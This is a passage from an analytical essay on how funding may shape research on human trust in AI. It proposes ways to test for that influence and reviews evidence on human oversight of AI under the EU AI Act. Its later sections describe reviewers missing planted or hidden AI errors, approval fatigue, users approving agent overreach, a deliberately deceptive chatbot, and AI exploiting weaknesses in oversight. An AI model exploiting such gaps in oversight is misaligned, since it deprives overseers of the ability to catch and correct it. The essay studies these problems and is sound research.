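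Researchers also reuse existing scales and software. A familiar scale makes it easier to compare results and satisfy reviewers, so it can spread long before anyone has checked it properly. Kim and colleagues will run their experiment in a free warehouse simulator that the Michigan pair created, as Esterwood's *Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* shows. Sharing the simulator saves other researchers months of work, and it also makes an experiment on apologies easier to run than one that needs new software.

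Inheritance of methods is the hardest of these explanations to separate from funding, because a funder may have paid for the original method. One Air Force contract was enough to influence a measure that laboratories with no military support still use. Researchers could separate habit from current funding by following laboratories whose funders changed. These laboratories should keep the same scale and fixed-reliability design if habit is the main cause, but change them within a project or two if sponsors choose the methods. Even if they kept their methods, industrial selection could still play a part, because it doesn't require any laboratory to change how it works.

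## What the publication record shows about funders and aims

Some researchers have counted who funds research on people and robots, and others have reviewed how trust studies define and measure trust. No published study appears to have combined the two to examine whether trust researchers' aims differ by funder. The existing studies still narrow the range of effects that funding could have had, and they provide much of the information needed for that comparison.

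### Military money at the HRI conference

Between 2006 and 2010, researchers acknowledged US military funding in about a fifth of the full papers at the main human-robot interaction (HRI) conference, or roughly 32 of 160. All of this money went to 21 American organisations, including universities such as Carnegie Mellon and MIT, the armed forces' own laboratories, the robot maker iRobot, and NIST, the civilian standards agency. Since American organisations wrote about 65 per cent of the papers, the military supported nearly a third of the American work. This share is large given that the military seldom mentioned trust in the budget descriptions CSET searched.

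The figure covers any paper whose acknowledgements name a defence department agency, such as DARPA, regardless of topic. It misses undeclared funding, and a paper it counts did not necessarily have a military use. Many of the papers had nothing to do with trust. About as many dealt with new technology as with how people respond to robots. Nobody recorded whether the military-funded papers tried to raise trust, calibrate it or do neither. The period also ends before the Air Force's 2012 call for trust research and DARPA's programme on explainable AI.

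People at the conference argued about military funding. The dispute became public in 2008, after a talk on building ethics into robots that can kill, and continued at a workshop in 2009 and a panel in 2010. It was mainly about whether researchers should help to develop weapons, which is a separate question from whether military sponsors bias research, for example by affecting which questions get studied.

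### What trust researchers cite

*Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI, including robots and self-driving cars. More than half had corresponding authors in the United States, Germany or Britain. About 58 per cent came from technical fields such as computer science and robotics, and 18 per cent from psychology and the social sciences.

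The number of articles rose steadily from 2011 to 2018 and jumped in 2021, after which growth slowed. The jump came a year after the European Commission's White Paper and the launch of Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, but public money may not have caused it. Few grants awarded in 2020 would have produced published experiments by 2021, and interest in explaining AI decisions was growing at the same time.

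Benk and colleagues recorded each article's authors, affiliations, country, keywords and references, but not its funding. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of Trust in Conversational Agents*, Aksoy and Bush examined keywords, disciplines, research clusters and international collaborations across 955 studies of chatbots and voice assistants. Reviews like these can show which ideas spread, and readers can then ask who funded them.

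At least four of the ten works that Benk's 1,156 articles cite most often have a known link to a sponsor.

| Work | Share of the 1,156 articles that cite it | Link to a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See's review of trust in automation | 25.9% | National Science Foundation grant |
| Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis of trust in robots | 16.4% | A co-author at the Army Research Laboratory, which also published a version |
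| Jian and colleagues' trust scale | 13.5% | US Air Force contract |
| Davis's 1989 paper on the Technology Acceptance Model | 10.6% | The model came out of a contract with IBM Canada |

Davis's model fits the idea that sponsors directed researchers towards adoption, because IBM wanted to know what people would use. The other three fit it less well. Lee and See told designers not to aim for greater trust, and Jian and colleagues wanted researchers to test their scale on systems of different quality. Hancock and colleagues counted any increase in trust as a positive effect but also warned about misuse. The list also includes a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman of how people trust each other within organisations. It has no sponsor with an obvious interest in machines, and 14.5 per cent of the articles cite it.

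Researchers still cite work on the calibration ideal. In every period that Benk and colleagues examined, the most cited works were Lee and See's review and Parasuraman and Riley's paper on misuse and disuse. But researchers often cite such works only to define trust in an introduction. Benk and colleagues closely read 128 of the most cited articles and found only six in which researchers had based their hypotheses about trust in AI on a theory of trust. Acceptance models were more common. Researchers used the Technology Acceptance Model in thirteen articles and a later theory that combines several such models in ten. A researcher can therefore cite Lee and See's warning against maximising trust and then run a survey that treats more trust as a step towards more use.

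Five of the ten most cited of the 1,156 articles seem to be about acceptance, as their titles mention adoption, acceptance, acceptability or people's intentions towards a technology. Only one of the ten titles mentions calibration. Choi and Ji's survey about adopting self-driving cars came second, with 700 citations by May 2023. The experiment with Iris, the talking car, came third with 693. General Motors paid for that experiment, which did not check whether the extra trust was warranted.

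A 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which introduced a method for explaining an AI model's predictions, is by far the most cited, with 9,120 citations. Most people who cite it are probably interested only in the method, not in its experiments on trust. In those experiments, the researchers asked people whether they would trust a prediction and which of several models they would choose. Choosing between models can test calibration if the researcher knows which model is better.

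Aims also differ between applications. Benk and colleagues found that researchers who study AI advice for decisions, for example in medicine, tend to aim for appropriate trust, because they want the person and the AI to perform well together. Those who study consumer products, such as chatbots and systems that recommend purchases, tend to aim for acceptance, adoption or sales. A company is more likely to fund research on consumer products, but a marketing professor with no grant might have the same aims.

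The selection of articles may also make calibration look rarer than it is. Benk and colleagues searched for the word "trust" and left out articles that measured only reliance. A study of overreliance that counts how often people accept an AI's wrong answers may therefore be missing from the 1,156 articles, even though it addresses what oversight requires.

### What reviews of calibration studies can and cannot count

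The most direct evidence on aims comes from *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023). They searched for phrases such as "trust calibration", "overtrust" and "trust repair", found more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. To qualify, a study had to measure trust, establish how capable the system was, and compare the two. They excluded studies designed just to raise or lower trust, such as those that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation.

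Wischnewski and colleagues kept about one paper in ten, but that proportion does not measure the share of trust studies that are about calibration. The other 900 or so papers were not all trust-raising studies, because the team also removed duplicates, theoretical papers, interview studies and work that had not been peer reviewed. Their search also used calibration terms, so it would have missed many trust-raising studies that never use those words.

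Their list of tasks is more informative about funders. About 20 of the 96 papers involved transport, 19 security and safety, 14 military operations, and only two medicine. Military and security tasks, such as searching images for dangerous objects, account for about a third of the studies that tested calibration properly. The military was also one of the most common settings in the 65 papers on appropriate trust that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed. It appeared in 18 papers, while consumer products and finance appeared in one each. They suggest that the severe consequences of misusing technology in war and transport may explain this.

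Defence funding does not appear to have displaced calibration as a research aim in this field. The publication record is weak evidence about funders, though, because a task's setting doesn't reveal who paid for the study. A psychologist with a civilian grant may ask students to spot enemy vehicles because the task has clear right and wrong answers, and an Air Force grant can pay for research on medical advice, as Richard Pak's did.

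Medicine was rare among the 96 papers for a different reason. Wischnewski and colleagues found various health papers but rejected them because the researchers tried to raise users' trust regardless of what the system could do. In research on automated driving, by contrast, they found many attempts to detect and reduce unwarranted trust. They speculate that people generally trust automation too little in health care. If so, researchers have good reason to want more trust there, but they still need to show that a particular system deserves it.

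Even the 96 studies that passed this test often could not show whether people trusted a system too much. Most of the researchers checked that people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. But if people rate a system that is right 90 per cent of the time at 6 out of 7, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time at 5, they may still rely on the worse system far more than they should. To find out, a researcher has to compare how often people rely on the system with how often they should. Only 18 of the 96 papers included such a comparison.

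*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* covers 83 papers and focuses more on methods than aims. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, using 11 definitions between them. This makes aims harder to code, because two researchers who both report higher "trust" may mean different things. In 46 of the studies, participants saw the AI's recommendation and then decided whether to follow it. In 14, they made a decision before seeing the recommendation and could then change their minds.

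Researchers who set out to study calibration seem more likely to use the better design of measuring trust more than once. Of the experiments Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 63 per cent did so, whereas 69 per cent of Benk's 128 highly cited articles measured trust only once. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different years and kinds of article, but the difference is what one would expect if people who care about calibration want to know how trust changes as users learn about a system. If sponsors affect aims, they may therefore also affect methods without asking for a particular design.

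### A test that would connect funders to aims

A better test would start with a sample of trust experiments and record who paid for each one and whether it was a trust-raising study. Benk and colleagues' public data would save a good deal of searching. The sample should also include studies of reliance and overreliance, because these include many of the studies most likely to count against the claim that funding steered the field.

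Coders should classify sponsors by what they stand to gain. What an army stands to gain depends on the programme, so coders would have to read the call for proposals. They should record every sponsor of a paper, then check whether the result changes when they leave out papers with mixed funding, such as those supported by both the Air Force and the National Science Foundation.

Searching papers for agency names would not be enough to identify their funders. The US Air Force Research Laboratory supported *How and why humans trust*, a meta-analysis, through a student programme. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education ran the programme under an agreement between the laboratory and the Department of Energy. A careless coder or a simple computer program could list the Department of Energy as the sponsor and miss the Air Force's interest in trust. Coders would also need CVs and employment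 records to trace company money, because Bak-Coleman's group found so little of it in published funding statements.

Coders could classify a study's aims by asking whether the researchers treated higher trust or use as success, and whether they checked that it was warranted. If they did the first but not the second, the study is trust-raising. Four studies with known designs would make good examples for training the coders.

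| Study | Was higher trust or use the desired result? | Did the researchers check whether it was warranted? | Trust-raising study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, the self-driving car with a name and a voice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Letting people adjust a forecasting model (Dietvorst and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, the model was known to be more accurate | No |
| Medical aids of different apparent ages and genders (Pak) | No | Yes, the aid's reliability varied | No |
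| The robot guide in a smoke-filled building | At first, partly | Yes, some people had seen it fail | No |

Dietvorst's experiment and the one with Iris both made people more willing to depend on a machine, so coders who looked only at the direction of the result would group them together. Coders who read only the introduction could misclassify the robot guide study, because its researchers began by asking whether people would trust such a robot and found evidence of overtrust.

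Coders can make such judgements consistently. When Wischnewski's group chose its 96 papers, three people independently judged 12 per cent of the remaining papers, and their agreement was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One person then judged the rest. A study of funding should have at least two coders throughout, because the subject is more contentious and one coder's opinion of companies or the military could affect hundreds of decisions.

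One team should code the funders and another the aims. Before the second team reads a paper, someone should remove author names, affiliations, acknowledgements and any brand names. The content could still hint at the sponsor, as an experiment about enemy tanks suggests military funding, so the second team could also guess who funded each paper. If coders rated sponsored papers as more focused on raising trust only when they had guessed the papers were sponsored, their expectations might explain the difference.

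To compare like with like, the researchers would also need to record each paper's year, field, country and application. Country matters because all the military money at the HRI conference went to American organisations, so a simple comparison of military-funded papers with the rest would partly compare Americans with everyone else. Application matters because people who study driving seem to have different aims from those who study health. The researchers should register their coding rules and analysis in advance, so that they can't choose the definition of "trust-raising" that gives the most interesting result.

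### A worked example

Suppose the coders classify 200 papers whose sponsors gain from adoption and 200 others. All the counts here are invented. In the first group 120 are trust-raising studies, and in the second 90 are. The odds ratio is

(120/80) ÷ (90/110) = 1.5 ÷ 0.82 = 1.83

The uncertainty is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

√(1/120 + 1/80 + 1/90 + 1/110) ≈ 0.20

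Sixty per cent of sponsored papers and 45 per cent of the others are trust-raising, which gives a risk ratio of 1.33 and an odds ratio of 1.83. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is about 0.61. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1.2 to 2.7. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

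A sample of 400 papers could easily miss a smaller effect. If the true shares were 50 and 45 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,560 papers in each group, or over 3,100 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many papers as Benk and colleagues found from 24 years of research. Finding no significant difference in 400 papers would therefore not show that funding has no effect.

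Undeclared funding would probably make the effect look too small. Suppose 50 of the 200 "other" papers had an undeclared sponsor, and 30 of those 50 were trust-raising, the same 60 per cent as in the declared group. Counting those 50 as sponsored gives 150 trust-raising papers out of 250 sponsored ones and 60 out of 150 others. The odds ratio rises from 1.83 to 2.25.

A difference in what the two groups study could have the opposite effect and produce the whole result. Suppose the counts break down like this:

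| Application | Sponsored papers | Trust-raising | Other papers | Trust-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 160 | 112 (70%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Safety-critical systems | 40 | 8 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Total | 200 | 120 (60%) | 200 | 90 (45%) |

Within each application, sponsored and other researchers are equally likely to produce a trust-raising study, so both odds ratios are exactly 1. The two groups differ overall because sponsored researchers work more on consumer products, where nearly everyone wants to raise trust.

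It is less clear whether this would mean that funders steered the research. If researchers chose to study consumer products for their own reasons and found sponsors later, funding had no effect on their aims. But if companies paid them to study consumer products when they would otherwise have studied cockpits, funding changed what the field studied, and adjusting for application would hide that effect. The analysis should therefore report both the overall and adjusted odds ratios. The overall ratio includes any effect sponsors had by choosing the subject, and the adjusted ratio shows whether a difference remains among researchers who study the same application.

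Combining all sponsors could also hide differences between them. Of the 120 papers that aimed to raise trust, 72 might come from 100 company-funded papers and 48 from 100 military-funded papers. The military share, 48 per cent, would then be close to the 45 per cent among the other papers, and company-funded papers would account for nearly all the difference.

### Why a difference would not prove steering

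Even if the odds ratio stayed at 1.83 after every adjustment, the reason might be that researchers who already wanted to raise trust were more likely to apply to companies. Waytz and Epley, for instance, had published work on human-like technology before General Motors funded the Iris experiment. Adjusting for year, field and country does not remove this difference, because two psychologists in the same country and year can have different aims. Coding the aims of each researcher's earlier papers would help, but many grants go to people who have published little on trust.

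A stronger comparison would use applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so these two groups should be similar in most other ways. Suppose that before the decision, 45 per cent of the papers in both groups aimed to raise trust, and that afterwards the share rose to 60 per cent among winners and 57 per cent among those who narrowly missed. Because the share rose by 12 points without the grant, the money might explain only 3 of the 15 points gained among winners.

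Even this comparison could underestimate a sponsor's influence. Applicants often redesign their research to suit a call, and those who are rejected may pursue the redesigned project with other money. The call would then have changed both groups' research, so comparing them would show little of its effect. Researchers could check for this by adding a third group, who worked on similar topics but applied only to funders with open calls.

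Such a study would also need to count papers as well as classify them, because companies can change a field by choosing which laboratories to fund, even if no laboratory changes its aims. Funders would have to release applicants' names and scores, at least in confidence, and companies would probably be less willing to do this than public agencies.

Finding no difference between sponsored and unsponsored papers would be just as hard to interpret. Among Benk's 128 highly cited articles, 17 used the scale that came out of the Air Force contract, more than used any other questionnaire. If an earlier sponsor shaped habits that every kind of laboratory has since inherited, comparing today's sponsored and unsponsored papers could give an odds ratio of 1 even though funding had influenced both.

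## What this implies for research on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

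The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays these duties until 2 December 2027 for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission must also publish guidelines on applying the article, for which it will need evidence about what human overseers can do.

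Studies of how to raise trust can't supply much of the evidence needed on human oversight. One of the EU AI Act's stated aims is to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", and a study showing that a friendly voice increases trust might help with that. But it would not show whether users notice a wrong answer, or whether they keep checking after a long run of right ones.

### Whether people notice errors

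Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to disregard an AI that keeps giving bad advice. In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. Some students discussed each question with a chatbot for up to five minutes, while others saw a single line naming an answer. On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

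| Share who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line advice, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| One-line advice, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount the bad chatbot. Those who didn't followed the bad chatbot at least as often as the good one (48 per cent against 38, a difference that could easily be chance). Most overseers are closer to the second group, because people tend to consult an AI about things they don't already know.

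The 67 per cent is also worrying because these students had been 95 per cent sure of their answer on average, and most of them gave it up because an AI that had been right all four times before gave a different one. Feedback protected people from a bad AI, but it may have made them more likely to accept a good AI's first mistake.

Being aware of the problem did not help much either. In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and they read a warning that the adviser might be wrong and instructions to think critically. Asked how often the chatbot was wrong, they rated the always-wrong one at 4.0 on a seven-point scale and the always-right one at 3.0. Yet on the last question, which they had been unsure about, 89 per cent accepted the always-wrong chatbot's answer, compared with 90 per cent for the always-right one. A company could therefore meet Article 14's wording on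 awareness with a warning label and barely change what people do.

The chatbot in these experiments was told to persuade and allowed to lie, so the results may exaggerate the danger from an ordinary assistant that makes honest mistakes. The students were also not experts, but experts have similar trouble. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones.

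Training may not be enough to help people catch an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70 per cent of the physicians consulted it, and the group with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done.

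Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But copying is only the crudest form of overreliance, and the comparison did not test what doctors would do with a wrong assessment.

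### How vigilance falls when errors are rare

Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of their last 40 suggestions wrong. A system that people use every day might be wrong far less often, which would make each error harder to catch. Psychologists have studied this problem for two decades in visual search, where people look for rare targets such as a weapon in a suitcase. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this is also true of trained radiologists and airport screeners.

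Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence people want before they report a target). When targets became rare, sensitivity did not reliably change, but the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift towards reporting that nothing was there.

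To see how such a shift affects oversight, suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI answers, 20 of which are wrong. On average, the wrong answers look 2 standard deviations more suspicious than the right ones, and the reviewer flags every answer above some threshold of suspicion.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average right answer | Errors caught (of 20) | Right answers flagged (of 980) |
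|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 155 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 |

The reviewer has the same ability in both rows. With the higher threshold, the reviewer misses 7 more errors but raises 133 fewer needless flags, which does less harm overall unless a missed error is at least about 20 times as harmful as a needless flag. A reviewer who becomes less vigilant as errors become rare may therefore be behaving sensibly. Moray made a similar argument about operators who seldom check a reliable machine. In a system that decides who gets arrested, a missed error could well be that harmful, and the lower threshold would then be the sensible one.

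Feedback could help people who oversee a poor system but make those who oversee a good one less watchful. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they had been right made the shift larger, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there had been no target. In the chatbot experiments, feedback let people recognise a bad adviser. It is uncertain how far results from visual search apply to reading legal advice or code. The smaller studies in the meta-analysis also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished.

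Researchers have tried to push the threshold back down. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told participants that they had missed cancers. The participants then missed fewer real cancers but raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both misses and false alarms, the number of misses did not fall. An employer who deceived staff this way would also risk losing their trust once they found out.

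Most experiments on AI advice use errors that are common enough to measure, so they probably overstate how many errors an overseer would catch when the system is nearly always right.

### What makes reviewers step in

Companies that use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, depend heavily on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

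In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each give a coding agent six programming tasks and review its work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a hidden fault that the checks missed in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A study that measured only confidence would have missed most of these failures.

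Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 attempts, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would show nothing unusual, but entering a charge and an equal refund would show that the balance wasn't zero. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 attempts, and in 5 of those they did not realise what it meant. How often people check would therefore be a poor measure of oversight.

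A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 attempts when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so this is more a reason to run a larger study than a finding to rely on. Participants also did better in the second half of the session, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, but practice could explain some of that.

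In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved an agent's actions one at a time accepted 96 of the 238 requests (40 per cent) that went beyond what the agent should have done. Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions as they came up.

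*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make approval decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A sponsor who wants fewer interruptions and one who wants better reviewing could draw opposite conclusions from the same approval rate.

### Who pays for oversight research

Governments, AI companies, philanthropies and science agencies all fund work on AI oversight, often together. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under control. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The fund had passed £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined.

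In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) joined the US National Science Foundation in a $20 million programme on the safety of machine-learning systems. The same year, OpenAI offered $10 million for research that included scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems that outperform them, often by using other AI. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. One of the call's 21 topics was how AI models might exploit weaknesses in human oversight.

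These totals don't show how much money goes to experiments on human reviewers. Most of it probably goes to work on the AI models themselves, and a psychologist who wants to study tired reviewers may struggle to fit a proposal under the funders' headings. That would be a form of agenda bias, even though all of these funders want AI to be safe.

A company has a commercial reason to hope that oversight works. Once Article 14 applies, a firm that sells a high-risk system will have to show that people can oversee it, and a study in which people catch most of the system's errors would help. A philanthropy that exists because its donors fear dangerous AI has the opposite incentive. If people can't catch an AI's errors, the philanthropy's warnings look justified and its work looks more urgent. Researchers who depend on its grants may have the same incentive, because a problem that turned out to be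 small would attract little further funding. Government institutes have mixed interests, since they answer to ministries that want both safety and adoption, and they need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

Either kind of sponsor could get the result it prefers, without dishonesty, through its choice of task. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the hidden fault 75 per cent of the time in the billing task and 8 per cent of the time in the hardest one. A company that tested reviewers only on tasks like the billing one could report that oversight mostly works, while a safety group that used only tasks like the hardest one could report that it almost never does. The chatbot experiments raise a similar question, because a chatbot instructed to mislead is a good test of a worst case but a poor guide to average use.

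Companies' motives are hard to infer from what they have said about approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports on several companies' answers to a US government consultation. Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue, in which users get used to prompts and stop reading them, as a core vulnerability. This counts against the idea that companies only want to hear that their safeguards work. Microsoft argued that an agent should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, which is sensible if reviewers have limited attention.

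A company that sells agents gains when they interrupt customers less often. Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for its coding tool partly to reduce approval fatigue. But approval fatigue can justify either better reviewing or less reviewing. Choosing between them requires knowing how many harmful actions get through under each, and independent researchers should be able to measure that.

### Possible remedies and their costs

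The most useful change would be for researchers to report how many errors people catch separately from how often they accept the output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) introduced a display that spelled out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. If the study had measured only speed and confidence, the display would have looked like a success. People's stated trust can also understate how much AI influences them. Everett and colleagues cite a study in several cultures whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

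Researchers would also have to count the right answers that people reject and the time people spend reviewing. Otherwise, a reviewer who flags everything would look perfect. Participants in the coding study took 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Small differences between systems can also have large effects on the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39 per cent of one system's work and 30 per cent of the other's.

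The main obstacle is that someone has to know which outputs are wrong. In a laboratory, the experimenter can plant errors, as in the calibration-sensitive designs that Miller and others recommend. In a hospital, a planted error could hurt a patient unless somebody removes it first. Participants may also become suspicious and check more thoroughly than they would at work. One programmer in the coding study said they checked more thoroughly because an earlier failure had made them think there might be a trap.

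Publishing a study's plan in advance (preregistration) is cheaper. Jones and colleagues predicted that people would come to rely more on a helpful chatbot than an unhelpful one even without feedback, and that true claims would be more persuasive than false ones. Neither prediction held in the main tests, and because the plans were public, the team could not quietly replace the predictions with ones that fitted the results. The physicians' trial is also publicly registered, as *Trust or Verify?*, so readers can compare its plan with its results. The 40 per cent approval rate for overreaching actions and the apparent effect of a visible failure both come from exploratory analyses and need a registered study to confirm them.

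A paper can include both planned and exploratory analyses if it labels them, which addresses some researchers' objection that registration discourages exploration. A more serious limit is that registration guards against biased results much better than against agenda bias, because it does not affect which questions researchers choose. A company could register a study of how a new voice affects acceptance, follow the plan exactly, and still learn nothing about whether users catch mistakes.

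Journals could help with the agenda by requiring authors to list each funder and grant in a standard, machine-readable form. Everett and colleagues, for example, give the numbers of their grants from UK Research and Innovation and the Wellcome Trust. If every paper included such numbers, a program could match thousands of studies to the funding calls they came from, and the proposed test of funders and aims would take much less work.

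Complying would take a few minutes per paper, though journals would have to enforce the rule. A list of grants would still omit other company support, such as equipment. The programmers in the coding study wore research glasses made by Meta, and a list of grants would not show whether the team had bought them, borrowed them or received them as a gift. A good form would cover this kind of support as well as money.

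Companies could also pay into a common fund and let independent reviewers award the grants, so that no company chooses the researchers who study its own product. The Alignment Project, which a government institute runs and companies help fund, is a step in this direction. Pooling works best when contributors want different results, as rival drug makers do. AI companies all gain if customers and regulators believe that people can oversee AI, so pooling their money would not cancel that shared interest. Including philanthropies that worry about AI would partly offset it.

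A contributor can also threaten to leave, and a fund that depends on yearly donations may avoid projects that would embarrass its donors even if no one asks it to. Commitments of five years or more, or a compulsory levy, would reduce this pressure, although a levy needs legislation and companies would oppose it. The fund's terms could also require contributors to provide the customer records needed for long studies of vigilance, while protecting users' privacy and giving contributors no right to approve the results.

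Finally, funders could explicitly request research on failures of oversight, as Open Philanthropy did when it listed weaknesses in human oversight among its topics. A call for proposals that named missed errors, fading vigilance and rubber-stamped approvals would attract researchers who would not respond to wording like the Air Force's. Through industrial selection, such calls could change the field even if nobody already working in it changed topic.

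One objection to funding research on oversight failures is that researchers would look for the tasks on which people do worst. A regulator who read the results might then conclude that human oversight is useless and drop it even where it works. A better call for proposals would ask how often people catch errors under stated conditions, how much time this takes them, and how many false alarms they raise. It could require applicants to draw their tasks at random from real work, set the error rate close to the one in actual use, and promise to publish whatever they find. Studies with rare errors need many more trials, so funders would have to spend more or make fewer grants. A company and a safety group could also agree in advance on the tasks and on what result would change each side's mind. That would take months of negotiation, but neither side could easily dismiss the outcome.
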